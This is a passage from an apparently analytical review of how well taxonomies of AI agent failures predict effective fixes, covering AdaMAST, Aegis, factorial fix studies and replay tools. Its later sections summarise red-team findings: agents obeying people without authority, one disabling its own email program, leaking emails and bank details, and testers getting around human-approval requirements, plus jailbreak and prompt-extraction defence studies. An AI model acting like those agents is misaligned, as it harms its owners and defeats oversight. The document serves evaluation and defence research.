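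A study is more informative if it keeps the procedure the same and changes only the taxonomy. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* with AdaMAST, a successor to MAST from several of the same researchers. They argue that a fixed list cannot anticipate the failures specific to one system's roles and tasks, so AdaMAST uses language models to write a new taxonomy for each system from that system's traces.

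The models first describe the tasks, the agents' roles and recurring signals such as tool errors. They then propose categories under three headings (the system as a whole, particular roles, and knowledge of the subject), remove duplicates and discard categories that the traces do not support. The median taxonomy has 20 categories. A failure belongs under the first heading if the remedy is to repair the harness or the agents' coordination, under the second if it is to change a role, and under the third if it is to supply knowledge. These predictions could be tested by trying all three remedies on failures from each heading, but none of the paper's experiments does this.

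A taxonomy must pass an agreement test before it is used. Four language models label five traces that were not used to write the categories, and discuss their labels. The taxonomy passes if their average kappa reaches 0.75 for broad areas of failure and the categories cover enough of the errors. Otherwise the pipeline revises the categories and repeats the test on five more traces, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues note that passing shows the categories can be applied consistently, not that they are correct. Even the consistency is uncertain, because the test is small, stops the first time the taxonomy passes, and relies on models that may share errors.

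One test of whether AdaMAST's categories are correct used TRAIL, a set of 117 traces that four software engineers had labelled using 20 hand-written categories. One panel of models labelled the traces twice, first with TRAIL's categories and then with 29 that AdaMAST had generated without access to the engineers' labels. The models' agreement with the engineers was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's. This is surprising because the engineers had used TRAIL's categories.

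The comparison groups all the categories into three areas (reasoning, planning and system), so it cannot show that the 29 categories are separate from one another. When the researchers mapped the models' labels to TRAIL's 20 categories, agreement was only about 0.34. The 0.682 figure counts a category if any one of the four models reported it. It falls to 0.500 if at least two models must report the category, and to 0.307 if at least three must. The paper does not apply these stricter requirements to TRAIL's categories. The engineers' labels are independent of AdaMAST's, but both sets come from traces alone.

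The performance comparison used SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 real software bugs. In the harness SWE-agent, GPT-5 had to stop and review its work after exploring the code, after its first edits and before submitting. Some runs reviewed in free text, others against MAST's 14 failure modes and others against AdaMAST's categories. A similar experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 in the harness Claude Code, which attempted each bug three times. In numbers of bugs fixed, the results were:

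| Basis of the review | SWE-agent (of 50) | Claude Code (of 150 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| No added review | 25 | 96 |
| Free text | 30 | Not tested |
| MAST | 34 | 101 |
| AdaMAST | 35 | 106 |

SWE-agent fixed 60% of the 50 bugs with free text, 68% with MAST and 70% with AdaMAST. The gap between MAST and AdaMAST is one bug in a single run, and a repeat could easily reverse it. The gap between free text and AdaMAST is five bugs. Because all the conditions used the same bugs, the comparison depends only on those fixed under one condition but not the other. Even if AdaMAST fixed every bug that free text did and five more, the most favourable case, an exact test would give p = 0.06. The advantage over no review is better supported, but it could come from the categories, from stopping to check, or from both. The comparison with MAST also favours AdaMAST, because its categories for SWE-agent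 came from that harness's own runs on this benchmark.

The categories can at least be used to check whether the expected failures became rarer. In the first Claude Code run, an LLM judge that did not know which list each agent had used labelled every attempt with AdaMAST's categories. Cemri and colleagues link AdaMAST's gain mainly to fewer failures of verification, such as ignoring import errors in the logs, but those fell from four to one with both AdaMAST and MAST. In total, the judge found 51 failures without a list, 48 with AdaMAST and 36 with MAST. Even by its own categories, AdaMAST reduced failures less than MAST did, although the agent using it fixed one more bug. With SWE-agent, AdaMAST's list included warnings about untidy patches and inadequate testing, but only untidy patches became rarer. They went from being the main failure in 13 attempts to none, while inadequate testing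 went from 12 to 14.

Other experiments in the paper were meant to separate the value of the categories from the way they are presented. A program repeatedly rewrites an agent system based on a description of each version's failures, and keeps the versions that score well. Descriptions based on AdaMAST led to better systems than free-form criticism on all five benchmarks, by 3.5 to 7.5 points. On the largest, a set of 655 olympiad problems, the final scores were 87.9% with free-form criticism, 89.5% with MAST and 91.9% with AdaMAST. With this many problems, the score of each final system is precise, but it comes from only one search, and another search with the same feedback might have found a better or worse system. The search with free-form criticism also ended after 26 iterations, while the one with AdaMAST ran for 97.

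Removing the three headings and leaving a flat list of categories lowered the average score by 3.3 points on TheoremQA, a set of 30 mathematics problems, and by 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of scientific knowledge. Neither difference was statistically conclusive, and 3.3 points on TheoremQA is one problem. Cemri and colleagues therefore call the headings a practical way to organise the categories, not the best possible division. In another comparison on TheoremQA, systems improved about as much whether the program received the same diagnosis as named categories (56.7%), ordinary prose (61.1%) or raw extracts from the traces (56.7%). The researchers conclude that a taxonomy is useful because it can be reused.

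### Counting each kind of failure before and after

Separate counts for each category reveal more than a total, especially if the researchers expect one category not to improve. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, studied agents that book flights, handle retail orders, manage files and search customer or medical records. They identified six kinds of failure in 142 failed traces and matched five of them with changes to the tools. For failure to follow the user's instructions, they had no repair. Adding up their counts for GPT-4.1 on 150 tasks gives the following:

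| Failure | Change to the tools | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not finding the necessary data | Show what lies beyond the current view | 13 | 2 |
| Losing track of its own location | Report the location after each move | 3 | 1 |
| Mishandling tool results | Do common calculations in the tool | 14 | 6 |
| Breaking the rules of the business | Check the rules in the tool | 4 | 4 |
| Running out of turns or tokens | Carry out the likely next step automatically | 12 | 8 |
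| Not following the user's instructions | None | 7 | 11 |

Four of the five treated failures became rarer, and the untreated one did not. A general improvement in the agent's attention would probably have reduced all six, so this pattern is some evidence that the categories differ. The evidence is limited because the researchers made all the changes together. For example, automatic steps might have reduced calculation errors by leaving the agent less to do.

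The counts also depend on one another. Song and colleagues label each run by its first failure, so fixing that failure can expose a later one. In the medical tasks, failures to find data fell from ten to none, but four runs then exceeded the token limit because the agents retrieved more data. A similar effect may explain the rise in the untreated category.

They developed both the taxonomy and the changes on these 150 tasks and kept 100 others for testing. Across three models, the changes raised success by 11.8 points on the development tasks and 7.0 on the test tasks. The gain on the test tasks is the better estimate of how useful the changes are.

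A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how to test a diagnosis more directly. Agents often failed at simple operations such as averaging a list of times. When Song and colleagues gave the model only the list, it calculated the average correctly, which suggests that the other material in its context had interfered. Moving the calculation into the tool would have helped whether the cause was this material or an inability to do the calculation, so the gain in performance could not have shown which explanation was right.

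### Controls that would test the categories

Generic advice is the easiest control to add. PARLEY's agents could receive instructions of the same length that recommend care and checking but draw on no taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues used a similar control in a test on 133 questions about documents. All the agents had to review and repair their work before answering, but only some could consult AdaMAST's categories. Those with the categories answered 69 questions correctly and those without answered 59, a difference that chance could explain (p ≈ 0.10). The two groups also received text of different lengths, so even a real difference might not be due to the categories.

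Improving a system more than generic advice does would show that a taxonomy's content helps, but another taxonomy might help as much. The natural comparison is with a taxonomy that other people or models build from the same traces, with a similar number of categories and equally long definitions. Cemri and colleagues instead used taxonomies borrowed from other subjects. When a program rewrote systems for MMLU-Pro using the matching taxonomy, the average score was 37.8%, compared with 33.3% and 35.6% using two borrowed ones. This fits their view that a taxonomy should suit its subject, though the margins are small.

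The borrowed taxonomies did better in a different procedure, which uses the categories to pick the best of five recorded attempts at tasks on a computer's command line. AdaMAST's categories for these tasks had raised accuracy well above that of a single attempt. But categories written for olympiad mathematics did at least as well in all three harnesses:

| Source of the categories | terminus-2 | Claude Code | ForgeCode |
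|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 73.0% | 72.4% | 87.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 74.2% | 72.4% | 88.8% |

The procedure also uses simple features of each trace, such as the number of errors, and learns which features to rely on. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that these account for most of the result. Without the comparison to rival taxonomies, the gain would have looked like strong support for the categories.

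Shuffling the labels tests whether an improvement depends on matching each failure to its diagnosis. An experimenter could label failed runs with PARLEY's six patterns and replay each run with only the directive for its pattern. In a second set of replays, the experimenter would shuffle the labels among the runs, so that each directive appears as often as before but usually with the wrong failure. The wording and length of the prompts would stay the same. If every directive repairs 30% of failures of any kind, both sets will show the same large gain of 30%, which means the gain does not depend on the labels.

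If the right directive repairs 40% of runs and a wrong one repairs 20%, the repair rate in the correctly labelled set will be 40%. In the shuffled set, some runs keep the right label by chance. Their expected share is the sum of the squares of the categories' frequencies, which is about 22% if the labels are as common as in PARLEY's error descriptions. The expected repair rate in the shuffled set is therefore 0.22 × 40% + 0.78 × 20%, or about 24%. The difference of 16 points measures how much the labels contribute overall. Finding out which categories account for it requires trying several interventions on each category.

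These controls need more data than a simple before-and-after comparison. If generic advice accounted for half of PARLEY's 10-point gain, an experimenter would need about 1,360 conversations with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the other 5 points. Hernandez and Wilson ran 200 conversations with their prompt.

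## Whether each category of failure responds to its own fix

To find out whether two categories of failure need different fixes, an experimenter has to try both fixes on both categories. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Repaired by fix a | Repaired by fix b | Advantage of fix a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 40% | 20% | +20 |
| Category B | 20% | 40% | −20 |

The category-by-intervention interaction is the difference between the two advantages, 20 − (−20), or 40 points. It would be zero if fix a repaired 40% of both categories and fix b repaired 20% of both. In that case, a study that tested only fix a on category A and fix b on category B could report two successful matched repairs, even though fix a would have worked better on both categories.

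An interaction can also arise because one category is harder to repair. Suppose fix a repairs 60% of A and 30% of B, while fix b repairs 20% and 10%. Fix a leads by 40 points in A and 20 points in B, so the interaction is 20 points, but fix a is three times as effective as fix b in both categories. A reversal, where fix a works better on one category and fix b on the other, is stronger evidence that the categories need different treatment, because this kind of difference in difficulty cannot change which fix works better.

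### A factorial study of agent failures

Jin and colleagues collected enough data to fill in such a table for real agents. They combined four models with four skill conditions and four harnesses, and tested them on 1,872 tasks from nine benchmarks. A skill here is a set of written instructions added to the prompt. The simplest harness used only the benchmark's own prompt. The second added a standard format for answers and tool calls, the third returned error messages and allowed up to three retries, and the fourth added one revision of the finished work. For the second and third harnesses, the researchers also varied the budget of tokens, turns and time. They ran each combination three times, which made nearly 900,000 runs in total. Because they used the same tasks for every combination, they could look up what happened to a failed task when only one component changed.

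They sorted failures into eight categories by the earliest decisive error in the trace, and made the following predictions:

- A skill should repair procedural failures, in which the agent has the necessary information but breaks a required step or rule.
- A richer harness should repair execution errors, actions on the wrong record or document ("state" failures), and answers in an unacceptable format.
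- A stronger model should repair faulty reasoning, missing facts and refusals to answer.

The eighth category, for runs that stopped too early or ran out of turns, had only one usable case. The test used existing runs. The researchers fixed the labels and predictions without looking at the outcomes, which is a weaker safeguard than making predictions before collecting the data.

The main test used 748 failures of the small model Qwen3.5-9B, working without a skill and with the second harness. The table gives the average score, in per cent, when the same tasks were run again unchanged or with one component changed. (A few execution tasks allow partial credit.)

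| Failures | Number | No change | Skill | Richer harness | Larger budget | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | 53 | 9.4 | **20.8** | 9.4 | 3.8 | 37.7 |
| Execution, state and format | 428 | 4.3 | 18.4 | **33.5** | 5.2 | 48.2 |
| Capability (missing facts and refusals) | 267 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | **65.5** |

The matched fixes are in bold. For execution failures, the matched fix beat the average of the other three by 9.58 points (95% confidence interval 4.77 to 13.93). For capability failures, the advantage was 64.54 points (58.68 to 70.16). For procedural failures, it was only 3.77 points, and the interval (−5.66 to 14.47) includes zero.

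Each of these gains compares fixes within a single category, so none of them measures an interaction between category and fix. A fix that works on every category will pass this test whichever category it is matched to. If Jin and colleagues had matched the stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, to execution failures, the gain would have been about 29 points instead of 9.58. They note that a stronger model replaces the agent instead of repairing it, and they also compare the fixes that keep the original model.

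The best evidence for separate categories comes from comparing the richer harness with the skill, leaving out the stronger model. The harness repaired a larger share of execution failures than the skill did, by 15.1 percentage points, but a smaller share of procedural failures, by 11.3 points. The interaction is therefore 26.4 points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 41 points by a rough calculation that treats the two fixes' results on procedural failures as independent. It is less certain that the skill is better for procedural failures, because the counts are small: the skill repaired 11 of the 53 and the harness repaired 5.

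The test may also have been unfair to the procedural category because it used a short skill written by a person. A skill that Qwen3.5-9B had refined from scored attempts raised the same model's score on this benchmark by 15 points, compared with 11 for the short one.

### Categories confounded with benchmarks

All 53 procedural failures came from UCSB SOP, a benchmark in which agents follow written operating procedures. All 267 capability failures came from SimpleQA, the benchmark of factual questions. The execution failures came from six benchmarks. The interaction could therefore mostly reflect differences between the benchmarks rather than the labels.

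The capability result comes from SimpleQA, where a fixed rule labelled every wrong answer a missing fact and every refusal an abstention. The richer harness asked again only if the answer was absent or malformed, so it did nothing about answers that were well formed but false. A larger budget hardly helps with a question that takes one turn. So two of the three mismatched fixes had almost no chance of working. The stronger model's 65.5% is close to its score of about 68% on all the SimpleQA questions, so the gain of 64.54 points mostly measures how many more facts it knows.

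Comparing categories within one benchmark avoids this problem. Jin and colleagues' results for failures of all four models allow two such comparisons. The figures are percentages of failures that improved, averaged over three alternatives each for the skill and the model.

| Benchmark | Category | Failures | Skill | Richer harness | Larger budget | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSB SOP | Procedural | 209 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 23.1 |
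| UCSB SOP | State | 37 | 41.4 | 8.1 | 10.8 | 73.0 |
| SimpleQA | Missing fact | 586 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 30.1 |
| SimpleQA | Abstention | 194 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 16.2 |

The researchers expected the harness to repair more state failures than skills would, but skills repaired five times as many as the harness. This did not show in the main test because it grouped state failures with execution and format errors. Skills beat the harness by 33.3 points on state failures and by 5.7 points on procedural ones, an interaction of 27.6 points in the opposite direction to the prediction. The two categories seem to differ, but partly in how hard they are to repair. A skill, a larger budget and a different model each repaired about three times as large a share of state failures as of procedural ones.

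Difficulty may explain even more of the difference on SimpleQA. Every fix repaired missing facts about two to three times as often as abstentions, and switching to a different model worked best for both. The four models may also abstain at different rates, which would affect the comparison.

Jin and colleagues tested the labels on these two benchmarks while holding the benchmark and original model constant. They found an association between category and successful fix that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0002). Adding the category to a statistical model that included the benchmark and original model improved its predictions slightly, but its AUROC rose by 0.81 points, with an interval that includes zero. They conclude that the labels carry some information beyond the benchmark but cannot yet predict, independently of it, which fix will help.

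### How accurate the labels were

For SimpleQA, a separate LLM judge, GPT-6-sol, agreed with the rule-based labels at a kappa of 0.77. For LiveMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics where Qwen3.5-9B had supplied the labels, kappa was only 0.08. The researchers excluded LiveMath from every analysis of categories.

In the second check, an LLM assistant labeled 200 failures without seeing the original labels, and one of the researchers reviewed its proposals. The researcher accepted all 200, so the check mainly compared the assistant's labels with the original ones. They matched on 156 failures (78%), but 120 of the 200 failures came from SimpleQA, where 119 matched. On the other benchmarks, 37 of 80 matched. On Amazon SOP, an aircraft-inspection task where every original label was "execution", 3 of 15 matched.

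Many of these disagreements would not have changed the predicted fix. In 51 (81%) of the 63 cases outside SimpleQA that the reviewer could decide, both labels pointed to the same component. To estimate the effect of the remaining errors, the researchers randomly changed labels at the rates seen in the check and repeated the analysis 2,000 times. The average gain for execution failures hardly changed, at 9.89 points, but the gain for capability failures fell to 34.8. These checks support the three broad groups much better than the eight categories.

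The results also cover only failures that the researchers could label, 2,225 of 3,939 before they excluded LiveMath. The richer harness fixed 5.4% of the unlabelled failures, compared with 16.8% of the labelled ones. Most of the unlabelled failures came from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several documents, so the few labelled failures from that benchmark are weak evidence of how its failures respond to fixes.

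### Error messages as a rival explanation

A simpler distinction may predict the harness's success as well as the taxonomy does. Jin and colleagues recorded whether each failed run of Qwen3.5-9B contained an error signal, such as a missing answer field, a rejected action or a failed tool call. They did this without using the results from the richer harness, which then repaired the following shares:

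| Benchmark | Failures with an error signal | Failures without one |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage) | 76.9% of 798 | 1.3% of 597 |
| HotpotQA, documents supplied | 63.5% of 52 | 1.8% of 1,595 |
| HotpotQA, agent must search | 24.2% of 1,430 | 1.5% of 1,379 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 21.5% of 2,362 | 17.4% of 645 |
| UCSB SOP | 4.0% of 25 | 10.6% of 832 |

Each comparison is within a single benchmark, so differences between benchmarks cannot explain the large gaps in the first three rows. On SQuAD, the harness was almost entirely correcting answer format, since 98.7% of the repairs followed a format violation.

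The signal also overlaps with the definition of an execution failure. The researchers assigned that label mostly from logged errors, and the richer harness works by returning errors to the model. The harness's success with execution failures may therefore show little more than that feedback helps when there is an error to report. A fair test of the taxonomy would compare execution and procedural failures that both produced an error message. If the harness fixed both kinds equally often, knowing whether a failure produced an error message would be enough to decide when to use the harness.

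The signal cannot replace the whole taxonomy, because it made little difference on spreadsheets and no clear difference on UCSB SOP. In one UCSB SOP task, the agent made a payment even though a precondition had not been met. This raised no error, so the harness had nothing to return. A skill with an instruction to make the missing check could help in such a case. The study also does not establish why feedback worked, because the richer harness combined error messages with extra attempts.

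### Failures that no fix repaired

Jin and colleagues considered four fixes for each failure: one skill, one alternative model, the richer harness and the larger budget. Averaged over all possible choices of skill and model, the share of comparisons in which none of the four fixes worked was 59.7%. If every fix repairs 0% of the failures in two categories, the interaction between category and fix is zero, whether or not the categories have anything in common. Such a study can therefore distinguish categories only through the failures that at least one fix repairs.

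Some of the remaining failures may need two changes at once. Qwen3.5-9B scored 25.9% on HotpotQA questions when it had to search for the answers. Adding a skill alone lowered the score to 24.0%, and a richer harness alone raised it to 26.8%, but using both raised it to 34.9%. Researchers who change only one component at a time would classify many of these failures as unfixable.

The study also tested a program that predicted the likely type of failure from each task's text and chose a fix accordingly. Its average score was 40.1%, compared with 45.3% for using the same skill and harness on every task. This is only weak evidence against the labels, because the program had no access to traces. The possible improvement was also small, since choosing the best option for each task from an earlier run gave only 49.2%.

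### Repair and resampling

Each new run in Jin and colleagues' study started the task from the beginning, so a success could mean that the fix corrected the original failure or that the agent took a different route and never encountered it. Rerunning the task without any change estimates how often the second happens. In the main test, unchanged reruns succeeded for between 0.4% and 9.4% of failures, depending on the group. For procedural failures, the richer harness did no better than an unchanged rerun.

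*Repair or Resample?* deals with this problem by keeping the failed run fixed up to a step the experimenter chooses. Its system, SymTrace, records every request the agents send to a model or tool, and each reply. To replay the run, SymTrace restarts the agents and answers each request from the record if its content and position match the original. If a request differs, the replay stops. At the chosen step, the experimenter can add a new instruction, and from then on the model and tools respond live.

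The researchers used SymTrace on 536 failures from three multi-agent systems attempting web tasks. With no new instruction, 80.78% of replays produced the same failure, compared with 67.97% of complete reruns. The difference was modest partly because most failures occurred early, when there were few recorded events to hold fixed. In 71% of cases, the replay reused only two or three events. When it reused at least nine, the failure recurred about 26 percentage points more often than in a complete rerun.

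A rerun can look like a repair because failed runs sometimes succeed when repeated, and successful runs sometimes fail. When the researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. In one failed task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. It never obtained the weather records, in the original run or the later attempts, but in one rerun it answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted. The agent said it had relied on general historical patterns, so the rerun had not fixed the original problem.

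With up to three attempts each, rerunning the whole task repaired 6.90% of the failures, asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.29%, and adding advice from a critic repaired 3.73%. In a more targeted method, fixed rules and an LLM judge looked for the first suspicious step. SymTrace then replayed the run up to that step and added an instruction naming the symptoms and the evidence for them. This repaired 20.15% in one attempt. A general instruction to check the work, given at a random step, repaired 3.73%.

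The comparison with the random step suggests that diagnosis helped, but it does not show whether theיmprovement came from the choice of step or the more specific advice, since the targeted method changed both. Giving the general instruction at the suspicious step would separate the two. The comparison with full reruns is also weakened by the log, which records 1,021 API calls for the reruns, fewer than one per attempt, and 1,328 for the targeted method, about 2.5 per attempt. Either the log is incomplete or many reruns ended almost immediately.

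The study divides failures into four categories: breaking a constraint of the task, repeating work without progress, continuing despite an unresolved error, and acting inconsistently with a plan or result. It gives repair rates by category only for reruns, reflection and the critic. The largest difference in how these rates vary by category is between reruns and the critic. Reruns repaired 12 of 125 constraint violations and the critic repaired 3. Of the 69 runs that repeated work without progress, reruns repaired 3 and the critic repaired 4. The advantage of reruns over the critic was therefore 8.7 percentage points larger for constraint violations, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance. Neither method was designed for a particular category.

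The targeted method used instructions based on the category, but the researchers never gave a failure the instruction meant for another category. Its 20.15% result therefore supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't show whether the four categories need different instructions. SymTrace could test this well, because an experimenter could replay the same run to the same step with different instructions. The main obstacle is that failures had an average of 2.77 of the four labels each, so an instruction for a different category would often suit the failure too. The experimenter would have to choose instructions for categories that the failure wasn't labeled with.

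### Evidence from separate studies

Arbuzov and colleagues claim that each fix for language models removes certain kinds of error and leaves others. They support this with 28 published results on six kinds of capability, including arithmetic, output format and access to knowledge. In one, letting a model write and run Python code raised its score on a set of difficult arithmetic problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problems. In others, software that blocks invalid output eliminated formatting errors.

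Most of these results fill only one cell of the two-by-two table. One study tests Python on arithmetic errors, and another tests blocked output on formatting errors. Calculating the interaction would also require testing Python on formatting errors and blocked output on arithmetic errors, using the same model and tasks.

Arbuzov and colleagues' main argument for selectivity is that a fix changes which errors remain. This is better evidence than a higher score. Suppose a model makes 70 arithmetic errors and 30 comprehension errors. A fix that removes 60% of each leaves 28 and 12, in the same proportions as before. If it instead removes 80% of the arithmetic errors and none of the comprehension errors, it leaves 14 and 30, so comprehension errors become the majority. This shift shows that the categories respond differently to this fix. But if arithmetic errors are easier to remove by any method,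 a second fix might produce the same shift, and there would be no reason to choose different fixes for the two categories.

Seven of the 28 results are true by construction. Software that prevents a model from producing invalid output will always eliminate invalid output. Such software is useful to a developer, but its success cannot test the category because no other result was possible.

The closest evidence comes from DebugBench, a benchmark of programming errors that Arbuzov and colleagues use as a negative control. DebugBench gave models the results of running their code, which helped with syntax and reference errors but was "unhelpful for logic errors". Comparing several categories within one study avoids many of the differences between papers. But the study tested only one fix, and logic errors may be harder to repair by any method.

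Jin and colleagues' results also show why figures from separate papers are hard to combine. On SQuAD, an 18-word skill telling Qwen3.5-9B to return the shortest answer raised its score by 66.2 points with the simplest harness. With the harness that returned errors, the same skill added 2.2 points, because the skill and the harness corrected the same formatting problem. Two papers that each used one of these harnesses would therefore report very different effects for the same skill.

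In the same study, only one of the three main fixes was clearly selective. The richer harness scored 33.5% on execution failures but did no better than an unchanged rerun on the other two groups. The skill did about as well on execution failures as on procedural ones, and the stronger model repaired many failures of every kind. The groups came from different benchmarks, so even the harness's selectivity needs to be tested within a single benchmark.

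### Why a response does not reveal the cause

A fix can work without correcting the cause of a failure. As in Song and colleagues' example of averaging a list, a tool that does the calculation helps both a model distracted by irrelevant text and one that cannot calculate. The two failures would respond identically to the tool, so the lack of an interaction between category and fix does not prove that two categories share a cause.

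Different fixes can also repair the same failure. On 300 SimpleQA questions, Qwen3.5-9B answered 5.0% correctly with no help. Jin and colleagues then told it to request a search whenever it did not recall a fact, and answered its requests with passages from the sources cited in the benchmark. Its score rose to 60.0%, and to 72.0% when they supplied passages with every question. Switching to the stronger GPT-5.6-sol instead gave about 68%. A developer who tried only the stronger model might blame the small model's ability, while one who tried only the passages might blame the lack of a search tool. Both fixes supply the missing facts, but neither shows whether the small model had never learned them or could not recall them.

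If two categories of failure on the same tasks respond best to different fixes, this interaction between category and fix shows that the failures differ in something that affects how well those fixes work. The difference could still be one of degree rather than kind, since retries might work best for small errors and a stronger model for large ones.

A fix can fail even when the diagnosis is right. When Qwen3.5-9B edited spreadsheets with the richer harness, it corrected about two thirds of the errors the harness reported, but only about a fifth of those runs produced a correct workbook, because other mistakes remained. On a set of programming tasks, the harness reported an error in at least 70% of runs, and the model corrected at most 2% of those errors. The error reports showed only that a test had failed, not what to change.

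## Categories from red teaming checked against defences and incidents

Jin and colleagues collected failures from fixed benchmarks, where every system attempts the same tasks. Red-team findings are a less even sample because they include only the failures that testers thought to look for and managed to produce with the tools and time they had. The number of findings in each category therefore depends on the testers' work as well as on the system.

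Suppose a team has 100 hours to test an agent and finds one failure every five hours, whatever kind it looks for. If the team uses 20 hours to look for data leaks and the rest to look for other failures, leaks make up 4 of its 20 findings, or 20%. If it uses 40 hours to look for leaks instead, they make up 8 of 20, or 40%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

In general, if testers spend h hours on a category and make r findings per hour, its share of the findings is

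share = (h × r) / (sum of h × r over all categories)

Reporting findings per hour removes the effect of time and, in this example, gives 0.2 for leaks in both cases. But r also depends on the testers' skill, and it falls as the easy findings run out. Even an accurate r measures how easily an attacker can provoke a failure, which may be only weakly related to how often ordinary users encounter it.

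The categories themselves can still be tested even if the testers' effort was uneven. A developer can measure what share of the known leaks a defence stops, however many leaks the testers found. That share may overstate how well the defence works if the leaks that testers find quickly are also the easiest to stop.

### Eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents access to email, a chat server, file storage and a command line, and had twenty AI researchers interact with them and try to break them over two weeks. The study focused on failures that arise when a model has tools, memory and contact with several people. It excluded known weaknesses of models, such as invented facts, unless these affected users' safety, so the lack of a category for invented facts is not evidence of how often the agents invented them. Shapira and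 colleagues wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, and they state that they were not estimating failure rates.

Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, along with five attempts that the agents resisted. According to the paper, each case illustrates "a distinct failure mechanism", but in at least three, the agent was acting on requests from someone with no authority over it. Under "disproportionate response", an agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret. Under "compliance with non-owner instructions", an agent handed over a list of 124 emails. Under "disclosure of sensitive information", an agent released a fictional owner's bank details. A rule limiting what people without authority over an agent can ask of it might have prevented all three, which would mean that the headings separate consequences more than mechanisms. The researchers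 could test this by adding the rule and repeating the requests.

The first case also depended on the setup, which happened to give the agent no tool for deleting a single email. With such a tool, the agent might simply have deleted the message.

### Microsoft's taxonomy and its revision

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) continued the company's earlier lists for machine learning with a taxonomy of failures in agentic systems. According to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), the first version came from interviews with practitioners, threat modelling across companies and the red team's early experience, and consisted largely of predictions about how agents would fail. The red team then spent twelve months attacking deployed systems, and the second version added seven categories.

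The new categories have different justifications. Two of them cover technology that had spread since the first version: agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Another, "goal hijacking", was part of "agent compromise" in the first version. Microsoft argues that redirecting an agent's goal is different from taking over the agent. A developer could test this distinction by checking whether some defences stop one kind of attack better than the other.

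The red team got around the requirement for human approval more consistently than it exploited any other failure. Microsoft describes the frequency of this failure as "very high" but does not give the number of attempts or the hours spent on each category. The categories also occur together. In many of the most serious attacks, the testers first got the system to disclose details of its design and then used those details to take the attack further. Such an attack could count as one finding or several, and a defence against the disclosure might also prevent the later failures.

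The taxonomy will also affect the next set of findings. Microsoft advises red teams to make the seven new categories mandatory, and testers who follow this advice will probably find more failures of these kinds even if the systems do not change. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a programme that brings in universities and regional experts to help identify emerging risks. They may notice failures that Microsoft's own staff overlook, so a change in the counts after they join could come from the new testers rather than from changes in the systems.

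### Training a defence on one family of attacks

A defence-transfer test is used to check whether different categories of attack need different defences. The experimenter trains a defence on examples from one category, then measures how well it works on new examples from that category and on examples from others. As with failures and fixes, the evidence for separating two categories is an interaction, in which each defence works better than the other against the category it was trained on.

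The test also has to include harmless requests, to identify defences that refuse everything. Such a defence stops every attack, so it would make any set of categories look like a single category.

*Rapid Response* (2024) is an early example from research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer requests it should refuse. It adapted a defence using a few examples of known attacks. The adapted defence substantially reduced the success of attacks like those examples and of attacks outside their distribution, with a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. This helps developers respond to new attacks, but it suggests that the defence had learned something common to many of them.

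*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a more direct test. Its researchers trained the same defence on each of three families separately and on all three together, with these average results:

| Attacks used in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.44% | 98.52% |
| Attacks written by people | 98.32% | 97.00% |
| Attacks from GCG, an automated method | 97.18% | 97.96% |
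| All three | 96.58% | 97.68% |

The defence trained only on plain requests did about as well as the one trained on everything. If each family needed its own defence, it should have done much worse on the other families. The defence with the highest rejection rate also accepted the fewest harmless requests, so part of its small lead may come from rejecting more requests overall. The averages could hide a weakness against one family, but a large one is unlikely at these rates. The three families could be a single category, at least for this defence.

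*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) studied four families of attacks that try to extract a system's hidden instructions. The researchers trained a detector on three families and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. It caught every attack from three of the families and 99.9% from the other, with no false alarms. The four families have the same aim and seem to need only one category for detection. However, the detector might have learned a superficial difference between the attacks and the harmless prompts, such as their length or source. Testing it on harmless prompts from a new source, matched to the attacks in length, would help rule this out.

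Transfer is not always so complete. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on two or three of five attack methods at a time, then tested it on attacks not used in training. Some combinations protected against these attacks much better than others. The paper suggests that similarities in meaning between attacks, beyond their surface structure, may explain the difference. But one combination might be better training material against every attack. The results would support a boundary between categories only if different combinations worked best against different attacks.

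Studies that compare many finished defences hint at such differences. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises two of them, one with 19 attacks and 9 defences and the other with 9 of each. Neither found a defence that was best overall. This could mean that different attacks need different defences, or that the most protective defence was slow or refused too many harmless requests. Readers would need the rates for each pair of attack and defence to tell whether the most protective defence varied by attack.

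The examples in a family may also have something in common besides the method of attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors on twelve jailbreak families. The published examples of one family all contained the same underlying request. A detector trained on these examples could learn to recognise the request's subject. It would then do well on new examples from the family and badly on other families, even if the attack methods were similar. To avoid this, the researchers built 850 examples of the family with 850 different requests, and also tested the requests without the attack. An experimenter comparing families could also use the same requests in all of them.

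### Ten failures and the methods built to reduce them

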